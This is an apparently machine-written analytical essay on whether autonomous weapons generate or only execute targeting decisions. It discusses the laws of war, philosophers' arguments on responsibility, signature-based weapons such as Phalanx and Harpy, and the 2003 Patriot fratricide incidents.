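# Deciding on Targets and Carrying Out the Decision: Can Machines Apply the Principles of War?

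## What a targeting decision consists of

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence, and a remotely piloted drone is not one if its operator decides on targets and force. States have argued for more than ten years over whether to ban or restrict these weapons, mostly in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The existing law of war applies in the meantime, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*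 (2026) notes.

Much of the dispute depends on what "select" means. It can mean deciding what may be attacked, which is generating a targeting decision, or finding and striking something that an existing decision covers, which is executing one. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks that autonomous weapons only execute targeting decisions. Many critics object that machines could not generate such decisions properly. The difference is easy to see in an ordinary air strike with a human pilot, because people other than the pilot mostly decide what may be attacked.

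### A strike on a compound

In 2018, the legal researcher Merel Ekelhof worked through such a strike in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The post describes a typical mission and draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

An F-16 is to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. Its bombs use satellite signals to steer themselves to given coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, a weather forecast, the recommended type and number of weapons, and an estimate of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and civilian property). The risk of collateral damage is low as long as the crew applies measures the planners set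 beforehand.

The flight follows a cycle called find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The pilot finds the compound by navigating to coordinates already stored in the computer. Fixing a target normally means identifying it by sensor, but the pilot cannot see this one and has to trust the aircraft's systems and the people who approved the target. Tracking takes no effort because a compound does not move. The "target" step usually involves considering the law, the collateral damage and the risk to friendly troops, but intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that before take-off. Because the risk to civilians is so low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without calling back. The bomb's computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb flies itself to the coordinates. Ekelhof observes that the pilot never gathers intelligence about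 the target or carries out any legal analysis.

A human being in the cockpit pressed the button, but almost all of the deciding about whom to attack had taken place earlier and higher up the chain of command. NATO's procedure, which Ekelhof (2018) describes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, begins with the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, which sets the goals of a campaign and approves broad target sets. A joint force commander turns the goals into tasks. To develop targets, staff then study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, which can take months. They also check that the intelligence is correct and test each candidate against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force). A board with legal and political advisers discusses the candidates, and the commander approves, rejects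 or suspends each one. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the collateral damage. A unit gets the job only after these steps, then plans it in detail and flies it. Afterwards, an assessment of the results feeds into the next round.

The strike on the compound contains at least seven decisions.

| Decision | In the compound strike | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | The council and the commander settle what the campaign is for | Political and moral judgement |
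| The target class | The council approves a set, such as enemy ground forces and their facilities | Distinction |
| The particular target | Staff propose this compound and the commander approves it | Distinction, plus a factual check of the intelligence |
| The weapon | Specialists recommend the type and number of bombs | Mostly technical, with a duty to spare civilians where possible |
| The acceptable harm | Specialists estimate the harm and the commander judges it | A technical estimate, then proportionality |
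| The release | The pilot presses the switch when the computer suggests it | Technical, in this case |
| The cancellation | The pilot or a superior calls the strike off if the facts change | Distinction and proportionality, applied to new facts |

Some of these rows, such as the one on acceptable harm, mix technique with principle. Software has helped estimate harm for years. Ekelhof mentions DCiDE, a program for estimating collateral damage, and the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates the effects of weapons. But once there is an estimate of how many civilians a bomb will probably kill, the commander still has to decide whether that is too many by weighing the deaths against what the strike is expected to achieve.

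Choosing a particular target from a class can also require judgment. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, distinguishes "enemy vehicle X at location Y" from "enemy vehicles of a certain type". If everything in the class is a lawful target, picking one out only requires recognising it. But NATO's target sets can cover electric power, transport and industry, and often include things that may not be lawful targets. Forces may attack a power station only if that particular station qualifies as a military target, so someone has to apply the principle again to each one.

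Targeting is easier when the target is a fixed compound and there is plenty of time to plan. When a target appears unexpectedly, forces use a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. The pilot may then receive very little information, sometimes not even the type of target, and their role in keeping the attack lawful can be quite different.

### The rules for attacks

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, codifies the principles in the table's last column. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki; the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey had not. The basic rules on distinction are also customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

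**Distinction.** Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such, as well as attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature, but a house qualifies only because of its location, use or intended use, so its status can change within days. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a house, school or place of worship is civilian, and article 50 requires the same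 presumption for people.

**Proportionality.** Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack that turns out badly was not necessarily unlawful. The protocol sets no number or ratio for what counts as excessive.

Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military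 one, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop.

Writers disagree about whether these duties fall on the weapon or on the people who use it. Roorda argues that no rule requires a weapon to be able to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones or to weigh harm. On this view, the law requires a lawful outcome, and a commander can secure one by using a limited weapon only where its limits would not make the attack unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban, assesses the robot itself against the rules and concludes that it would fail to meet them. The wording of article 57 supports Roorda on planning, since it addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks.

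The duty to cancel an attack is harder to reconcile with this reading. Roorda himself points to the moment after which humans can no longer influence an attack's violent effects. For a sniper, that moment is the trigger pull. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for targets by itself, it comes at launch, before the weapon has found anything, so no human can act if a target's status changes afterward. Roorda's remedy is to plan for such changes in advance, for example by shortening the mission, shrinking the area or restricting the kinds of target. This makes a change less likely, but no one can respond if it happens.

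### How people lose and regain protection

Status changes for people as well as for houses. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The protocol does not define direct participation, but guidance the ICRC issued in 2009 proposed three requirements, all of which an act must meet. According to Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*, the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill protected people or destroy protected property, and it must cause that harm directly, in one step. The act must also be designed to help one side of the conflict by hurting the other, which the ICRC calls belligerent nexus. A civilian's act of shooting at a passing patrol meets all three requirements, but making shells for some unspecified future operation does not cause harm directly enough.

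Combatants can gain protection too. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule also protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat*. Whether someone is wearing a uniform is therefore not enough to determine whether they may be attacked.

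Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight, reaches much the same principles from moral premises. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, follows the version in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In this version, non-combatants have a moral claim not to be killed intentionally and combatants have no such claim against their enemies, though some later theorists would draw the line elsewhere. Proportionality is part of the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is only foreseen. Walzer rules out bombing civilians to frighten their government into surrender, because the attacker needs them to die. He allows an attacker to bomb a munitions factory knowing that people next door will die, since the raid would serve its purpose without their deaths, but only if those deaths are not excessive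 for the good achieved and the attacker has taken due care to avoid them.

### The loop, and two kinds of autonomy

Most discussions of autonomous weapons classify them by the human's role. Human Rights Watch defines a human as *in the loop* if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and *on the loop* if the weapon acts by itself but is supervised by an operator who can override it. The human is *out of the loop* if the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

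The F-16 pilot is plainly in the loop under this scheme but decided almost nothing. The same could be true of an operator who approves whatever a computer proposes. Conversely, a weapon with nobody in the loop might carry out a decision that people made in detail the day before. The scheme is based on who is present when the weapon is released, with little regard to who decided what may be attacked. Ekelhof concludes that control over targeting is distributed across many people, and Roorda that "out of the loop" makes sense only on a very narrow idea of the loop.

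"Autonomy" is ambiguous too. Leveringhaus (2013), in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, uses *operational autonomy* for a machine's ability to carry out a task without an operator. Even a landmine has it in a crude form. *Moral autonomy* is a property of persons. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes it as the capability to choose life-guiding principles and goals. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, adds that morally autonomous agents can respond to reasons, own the way they reach their decisions, and answer to others who demand a justification. In Battaglia's view, no current machine does this, however independently it operates.

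Both philosophers deny that weapons are moral agents. Battaglia uses this to support the view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong, however advanced the technology. Leveringhaus concludes from it that we should ask whether people may use a given weapon against a given target, rather than whether robots may kill. A machine's lack of moral autonomy also doesn't determine how much of the table it could handle, because it might still apply, well or badly, a principle that someone else has chosen.

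Two questions remain. Which of the seven decisions can a machine make? Does it matter morally if a weapon makes none of them and only carries out what people have already decided?

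## A weapon programmed to hunt tanks: the argument that machines only execute

In several texts since 2013, Leveringhaus has defended the view that autonomous weapons only execute targeting decisions. Leveringhaus concedes more to the machine in the later texts than in the first, and these concessions affect how far the view holds.

### From soldiers under orders to the micro-choice

In the 2013 essay, Leveringhaus answers critics who find it perverse that robots should "choose" their targets. Leveringhaus argues that a robot is not a moral agent, so nobody would be justified in praising or blaming it. Soldiers also act under orders, so other people choose their targets, and the same will be true of robots because humans will program them. A military that let machines decide whom to kill would in effect abolish itself as an institution, and Leveringhaus doubts that any military wants that.

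The essay describes humans programming robots to attack "particular targets". This account suits a missile that flies to stored coordinates, but it poorly suits the kind of weapon the critics had in mind, which receives a general description and searches for things that fit it.

*Robo-Wars*, a 2014 policy paper by Leveringhaus and Giacca, comes closer to describing that kind of weapon. They doubt that any algorithm could make the value judgements that proportionality requires, but point out that it might never have to. A human operator could make these judgements for a mission and then program the robot with the information it needs. The robot would make no proportionality calculation of its own, and it would be on a continuum with the precision-guided weapons that armies already use.

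But they add that a robot that cannot tell combatants from civilians may cause disproportionate damage, no matter how carefully the operator judged beforehand. Battlefields also keep changing, so someone has to keep judging proportionality during the mission, which would require direct human supervision. They conclude that lawful uses are very limited for now, and mention remote areas and fights between machines as possible ones.

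In the abstract of *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018, first published online in 2016), Leveringhaus writes that killer robots are best seen as "executors of targeting decisions made by their human ...", though the article still identifies something morally bad in such execution. According to Phelps's review in the Royal Air Force's journal, Leveringhaus also considers in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) whether autonomous weapons are unprecedented or a continuation of precision-guided systems.

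In the 2022 chapter, the machine no longer simply receives its targets. Leveringhaus imagines a programmer, Tam, who programs a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Tam makes the macro-choice, which is the decision to take life. But the weapon has some leeway in how it carries out the instructions. It may attack one combatant rather than two others who fit the description equally well, and nobody may be able to find out why. Leveringhaus calls this the micro-choice.

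Taken together, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. Before the weapon starts, people choose a target class and program the weapon with it.
2. The program lets the weapon attack only members of that class.
3. Which member it attacks, and when and where, makes no difference to whether the attack is permissible.
4. Someone who picks among targets that others have already approved is carrying out their decision, as soldiers under orders do.

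If the premises are true, the weapon carries out a targeting decision rather than making one. The critics' doubts about whether a machine could apply distinction and proportionality would then matter much less, because people would have applied both before launch. The argument does not need the point about moral agency, because the soldiers in the fourth premise are moral agents and still carry out other people's decisions.

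The third premise seems to be the weakest. Leveringhaus defends it by comparing the weapon with a mortar. An artillery operator fires a shell towards enemy positions, and it may kill any or none of the soldiers nearby. Often the only explanation for a particular soldier's death is that he was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. If he is not wronged when the shell lands near him rather than near someone else, it is hard to see why he would be wronged by a machine's micro-choice.

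This seems right for combatants but not for bystanders. Suppose that a weapon has one missile left and finds two enemy tanks, one in an open field and one next to an occupied farmhouse. Its program allows it to attack either. If destroying either would bring a similar advantage, article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to strike the one in the field. As *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out, this is the Protocol's only provision that mentions selecting a target. So one of the principles can apply even to a choice between two targets of an approved class. The programmer can tell the weapon to prefer tanks far from buildings, but only if they have anticipated the problem.

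### "Attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00"

The 2022 chapter mentions a weapon programmed to search for enemy tanks and destroy them. It would be restricted to tanks, but nobody could easily predict which tank it would attack, or where and when. Suppose a commander launches such a weapon, an armed drone, in the morning with the order "attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00". Staff have checked that the area is farmland and that the civilians have left.

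The order settles quite a lot:

- The target class is tanks on the enemy's side. A tank is normally a military objective by its nature, so a single decision can cover all of them.
- The weapon may attack only inside the area and only until 18:00.
- The commander has accepted the likely harm to civilians, given what staff knew about the area that morning.

The instruction to hunt tanks doesn't settle which tanks the drone will strike, how many, in what order or exactly when. These details matter little if five identical tanks are standing in an empty field, but three other cases are harder.

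**Friendly troops have captured one of the tanks.** Whether a tank is an "enemy" depends on whose side it is on, but the drone's sensors measure its shape and heat. The captured tank therefore still matches the signature in the program, even though the order excludes it. If the drone fires, it hits something the commander's decision didn't cover, so this is a failure of execution. Preventing it takes better information, such as a radio beacon on the captured tank or a message to headquarters, and doesn't require anyone to weigh principles. Air forces have long had a system like this, called Identification Friend or Foe. *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) explains that it sends an unidentified aircraft a challenge, which the aircraft must answer or risk being shot down.

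**A tank is parked at a clinic.** The order's wording covers this tank, but the commander accepted the likely harm on the understanding that the civilians had gone, and patients are now a few metres from the target. Whether to strike is a new question of proportionality that the order doesn't settle. A careful planner could have added "but not within 500 metres of a known clinic". The drone would then only need to measure a distance, but some tanks would escape and the rule would protect only the clinics on the map.

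A tank's crew have climbed out to surrender and are standing on the hull with their hands up. The tank is still a military objective, and the drone's side could destroy it once the crew were clear, but the crew are now *hors de combat*. Leveringhaus and Giacca ask whether a machine could adequately identify a combatant who has expressed the will to surrender, and find no clear answer. An exception for surrender is much harder to write than one for clinics, because a white cloth, a stopped engine or a turret pointing backwards may signal surrender or mean something else.

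With nothing more in its program, the drone fires in all three cases. It would be misleading to report that the drone decided the patients were an acceptable loss, because nothing in its program accounts for them. To that extent, Leveringhaus's description still holds for the clinic and the surrender. But both cases call for a fresh targeting decision, and nobody makes one. With a weapon like this, a missing decision is a more likely problem than the bad machine decisions critics often warn about.

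### Is recognising a tank already a judgement?

The main objection to Leveringhaus applies even in the empty field. The commander approved only a class of targets, so someone or something still has to decide that a particular object is an enemy tank. On this view, the real targeting judgement takes place there.

Sari provides the best legal support for the objection. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object that the attacker is going to strike. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, the attacker must still verify that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. A commander can't rely on the target's location either. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, an international appeals chamber refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place and insisted on looking at specific incidents.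 Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating an autonomous weapon, though he reads the ICRC as suggesting that the operator has to.

Sari breaks verification down into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means establishing which object is under attack. For the tank order, headquarters can do most of the legal characterisation in advance, but the drone gathers information about the particular object and picks it out after launch. Engineers can test the sensor's reliability beforehand, but nobody checks the reading it gives at 15:40. Proportionality applies to attacks on military objectives, so a commander who has not fully verified the target cannot finish the proportionality assessment either.

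This shows that the law requires something more once the weapon meets a particular object, but not that the missing part is deciding what may be attacked. Telling a tank from a lorry is a question of fact. A drone that gets it wrong may kill a lorry driver, but its mistake is one of recognition. A person who thought that all lorries could lawfully be attacked would be making a different kind of mistake, about what counts as a target.

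In a more philosophical version of the objection, recognition is not so simple. Schieman (2022) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following laws and other abstract rules is far more demanding than people may realise, because rules are of many different kinds, meanings vary, and rule-following takes what he calls global reasoning. The objection succeeds against some orders and not others, probably depending on their wording. Applying the word "tank" demands rather little, "enemy" demands more, as the captured tank shows, and "military objective" demands a great deal, since it can depend on what people are using a building for.

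Bartneck and colleagues offer a finer division that helps here. They separate three functions that a weapon might perform without a human operator:

- *defining* targets, which means deciding what classes of object it will engage;
- *selecting* a target by means of its sensors;
- *engaging* the target, which means firing.

In 2020 they wrote that many existing weapons could select targets and many could engage them, but none could define them. Their example is the Patriot air-defence system, which can select a target by itself but is designed to launch only after a person presses a confirm button.

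According to Sari, the widespread working assumption in 2026 is still that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. He considers it unrealistic at present to deploy a weapon that runs the whole targeting process by itself, because it would need nearly the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. The most often cited candidate for such a weapon is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it finds something to hit). A United Nations panel described it as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account doesn't establish that the munition developed and validated targets on board.

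In these terms, critics who warn that machines will "select" their targets often mean defining, while Leveringhaus means only selecting. Diplomats have also used the word in different senses. Sari reports that in 2018 the United Kingdom distinguished between detecting a target by parameters set by a controller and selecting one through the system's own reasoning. By that definition, the tank-hunting drone only detects targets. Under the draft text before the UN expert group in June 2026, a system can count as an autonomous weapon even if a human has determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The drone therefore selects its targets under the 2026 text. This is compatible with Leveringhaus's view, since the text also treats the class as defined by people.

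### Soldiers recognise targets too

Leveringhaus's comparison with soldiers offers a reply to the objection. A human tank gunner ordered to engage any enemy tank in a valley does much the same as the drone. The gunner looks at a shape through the sight, concludes that it is an enemy tank and fires. If recognising a target amounted to making a targeting decision, every gunner would be making them, and it would be hard to explain what the commander, the lawyers and the intelligence staff had contributed beforehand. People would normally say that the gunner carried out an order, even if the gunner had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

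The reply holds in ordinary cases, but a decent gunner faced with the clinic or the surrendering crew will hold fire, call headquarters or refuse. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) uses this to challenge the comparison between soldiers and machines. A soldier can always refuse an order, and others expect the soldier to refuse an unjustified one. Training and discipline restrict soldiers too, but these limits are not part of what they are, as they would be for a machine.

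The gunner carries out the order but can still make a new decision if the case calls for one. "Attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00" can be short because the commander relies on the gunner to hold fire if the crew surrenders, the tank turns out to be friendly, or there are patients next to it. A drone won't make these exceptions on its own, so the same words give it a different and much cruder order. To give the drone the order that the gunner received, the commander would have to spell out the exceptions, which is feasible for clinics on a map but perhaps not for surrender. The 2013 claim that robots will act under orders just as soldiers do doesn't account for this difference.

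A defender of Leveringhaus could accept all this and add that it restricts where a commander may use such a weapon. In a desert with no civilians, most exceptions will never come up, though surrender still might. Leveringhaus and Giacca reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

### Who decided, if the machine did not?

If nobody judged the clinic's patients an acceptable loss, it may seem that nobody is to blame for their deaths. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, and argues that such weapons are impermissible because they leave a "responsibility gap". He argues that ethical warfare requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the harm. In his view, this can't be the programmers or commanders, because they could not foresee everything the weapon would do, or the weapon itself, because it is a machine.

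In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard writes that this argument presupposes an incoherent picture of the weapon, as something that makes genuine decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. His blog post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) sets out the alternative as a dilemma in which the weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't.

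If the weapon only executes human decisions, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction. Robillard compares the weapon to an institution, arguing that it makes no moral difference whether a set of collective decision procedures exists as software or as an office building full of workers.

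If the machine is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, as a person would. But it might also have rights or interests, in which case switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight could be serious wrongs.

Nobody who launches the tank-hunting drone thinks they are wronging it, so the drone is on the first side of the dilemma, and the people who planned the attack have to answer for the clinic. They knew the drone would fire at any tank, and they could have checked a map. This fits Leveringhaus's argument in the 2022 chapter that people who deploy a weapon knowing it may behave unpredictably choose to impose a risk on others.

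But the dilemma depends on the assumption that only a moral agent can make a genuine decision. A chess program is not a moral agent, yet it often produces moves that its programmers could not have found. A future weapon might similarly apply distinction or proportionality to facts that no human has seen and reach a verdict that no human had reached. Its makers and users could still be responsible for the attack, but the weapon would have generated the targeting decision, in the sense used here, because it would have settled what may be attacked. Robillard's argument is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but it does not establish who or what generated the decision.

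A reader who commented under the blog post raised a more practical difficulty. If a weapon's behaviour comes from machine learning, and many people each contribute a necessary but insufficient part, their actions are only very weakly connected to the outcome. Even if Robillard is right that no gap exists in principle, investigators might be unable to say whom to blame. This problem is manageable with the tank order, because one commander gave it in plain words. It would get worse if the target class existed only as a pattern in a trained network.

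Bellaby's distinction resembles the one between operational and moral autonomy, but his conclusion is far less relaxed. He contrasts a machine that acts *autonomously* within its programming with one that has *autonomy* and could rewrite its own basic assumptions. With the first kind, people remain responsible. Bellaby assigns responsibility by asking who had a duty of care, who knew or should have known the implications, and whose actions mattered causally. By these tests, politicians and senior commanders bear the most responsibility, the programmer bears less but always some, and the soldier who merely presses the launch button bears hardly any. One person's large share doesn't reduce anyone else's, because responsibility isn't a fixed total.

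Bellaby is troubled that these people must answer for particular choices they can neither control nor reasonably predict. The second kind of machine could perhaps answer for itself, but it might also disagree with its orders, which would make it too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon. Bellaby therefore opposes replacing the human in either case, whereas Robillard finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. Both agree that today's weapons do not decide in a way that relieves people of responsibility.

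### Kind or degree

Any attack of this sort raises two questions. The first is whether it is permissible to attack this kind of object, in this place and with this much harm. The second is whether the object ahead is of that kind. Answering the first requires the principles of war, while answering the second requires good sensors and accurate information. Someone can be excellent at answering one and hopeless at answering the other.

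However, orders vary in how much of the first question they leave unanswered, and the tank order is one example.

| Order | What still has to be settled after launch |
|---|---|
| Hit the tank at these coordinates | The weapon's own position |
| Attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00 | Whether an object is a tank, and whose |
| Attack any vehicle helping the enemy's advance | What each vehicle is doing, and whether that makes it a lawful target |
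| Attack any military objective in this area | Distinction itself, for every object |
| Stop the enemy's advance | All of this, and which attacks are worth the harm |

The first two orders leave mostly factual questions open, at least while there are no civilians in the area. A weapon that could follow the last two properly would be generating targeting decisions, even though a human had given it an order. In the third, a lorry might be carrying shells or flour, and the weapon would have to do more than tell them apart. An advance order from a human is therefore not enough to show that the machine only executes. The order also has to be specific enough for the weapon to follow it without applying the principles.

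Real weapons also differ by degree. Sari describes homing missiles that an operator fires expecting them to find and lock on to one intended target. If the operator widens the settings so that the missile may attack any target of a given class within a search area, it becomes much like the tank-hunting drone, even though its seeker and warhead haven't changed.

Learning creates a different problem because it can affect the class of targets itself. A learning system has to extrapolate to cases its programmers never gave it, and Bellaby notes that the further these are from the known cases, the more likely its answers are to diverge from what people expect or could justify. Some of this is still recognition, as when a drone has to identify a tank under unfamiliar camouflage. But Leveringhaus also worries about a robot that is hit with a rock by a child during an occupation and "learns" to treat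 children in general as threats. No human approved children as a target class, so a weapon that attacked them on this basis would not be carrying out anyone's decision. The claim that machines only execute therefore holds only if the class in the program is still the one people approved.

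## Ship-defence guns and radar-hunting munitions: weapons that attack by signature

The tank-hunting drone is imaginary, but armed forces have used weapons that find their own targets since the Second World War. These weapons identify a target by its signature, a small set of measurable features such as a noise, a flight path or a radar emission. People decide in advance what the weapon may attack and choose a signature to represent it, and the weapon then attacks whatever matches it. If Leveringhaus's description fits any existing weapons, it should fit these.

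### A torpedo, a gun and a munition that waits

In 1943 German submarines began to use torpedoes that steered by sound. Older torpedoes followed a preset course, so the crew had to predict where the enemy ship would be when the torpedo arrived. The new ones ran straight for a short distance, then picked up propeller noise through underwater microphones and turned towards it. Engineers tuned the model introduced that September to the sound of the warships escorting Allied convoys.

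The submarine's commander had decided to sink an enemy warship and judged that one lay in the direction he fired. If several ships were within range of the torpedo's microphones, their noise determined which one it hit. But the microphones could not distinguish an enemy propeller from a friendly one, so crews had orders to dive and run quietly after firing in case the torpedo turned back towards them. The Allies soon began towing noisemakers behind their ships to draw the torpedoes away.

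Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. In automatic mode, the gun's radar searches the sky and its computer checks whether an object is heading for the ship at a speed within set limits. If so, the gun fires, tracks its own bullets to correct the aim, and stops once the target is gone. Sailors decide when to switch on this mode and can halt the firing. When they switch it on, they are in effect deciding to shoot down anything that approaches the ship the way a missile would.

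Other things sometimes match that description. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the battleship. In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

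The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars. Sari describes it in a post for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. People decide beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, compile the library, and set how close a match has to be. The machine gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the particular emitter.

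Sari's other example, the SPICE-250 guided bomb, does more of the targeting itself. Before the strike, its software learns what a type of target looks like, and it then compares the camera image with what it has learned. The features it uses are proxies, because a rocket launcher's shape doesn't make it lawful to attack, even if most things with that shape are launchers.

None of these weapons applies distinction or proportionality, because the Harpy has no way to represent a civilian and Phalanx has no way to measure military advantage. So Leveringhaus is right about the machine's role here, but these weapons execute decisions well only in some circumstances.

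### When a signature is good enough

Suppose a commander has decided that enemy air-defence radars in a certain area may be attacked. The Harpy will attack emissions that match its library. Its attacks will stay within the commander's decision only if nearly everything that matches is an enemy air-defence radar and the facts the commander relied on remain true until the strike.

The most obvious condition is therefore a reliable signature. Radar emissions meet this condition well because very few civilian objects transmit like a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. However, an emission is better evidence of the type of equipment than of its owner. Russia and Ukraine have both used Soviet-designed air-defence systems, so a library entry for such a system could match radars on either side. The captured tank posed the same problem, and the remedy is similar, either better information or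 an area with no friendly radars.

The signature also has to correspond to something that keeps the target lawful to attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, so there is a much lower risk that they will have become civilian objects by the time of the strike. The paper contrasts them with a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. A weapon could recognise that bus reliably by its signature and still hit it after it had returned to civilian use.

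Even a perfect signature gives no information about what is next to the target. A Harpy will receive the same emission from a radar in the desert as from one beside a block of flats. Its operators can judge the likely harm to civilians only from what they already know about the area, so they need to use it where there are few civilians, or at least where civilians are unlikely to come near the targets. Such places are much easier to find at sea, which is probably one reason navies were comfortable with automatic guns so early.

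In a Lieber Institute post, Sari considers programming a weapon to break off any attack that would raise a legal question it cannot handle. This is the least technically demanding option he discusses, but the weapon would have to break off even if only civilian property was at risk, because that also requires a proportionality judgement. It would also need a sensor that could detect these situations, which an anti-radar seeker alone cannot do.

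The remaining conditions, a limited area and a short time, matter because the commander's information goes out of date. The operator's assessment of the targets degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Ireland's delegate made this point in Geneva, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Phalanx covers a small area of sea and air around the ship, and the crew can see much of what happens there. A loitering munition may search a far larger area for hours, with nobody looking at the ground below.

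An anti-personnel landmine, by comparison, fails on every count except area. Its signature is pressure on the ground, which can come from a child or a soldier, and it may stay active for decades after the people who laid it have left. It "only executes", since it applies no principles and doesn't decide whom to attack, yet most states have banned it. So even if Leveringhaus's claim is true of a weapon, it is a weak defence of that weapon unless the signature, place and duration are also suitable.

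### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Bartneck and colleagues gave it as an example of a weapon that fires only when a person presses a button, but it also has an automatic mode for defending against many missiles at once. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

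In the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes on radars such as the battery's own, because of the way it was flying. The board found several contributing causes:

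- The classification criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the board thought that they should have matched the threat from Iraq.
- The battery sent an electronic challenge and received no reply. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the other ways of checking.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace.
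- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a false missile track appeared on the operators' screens and that the battery was in automatic mode, so an order to bring the launchers to readiness was enough to make it fire.

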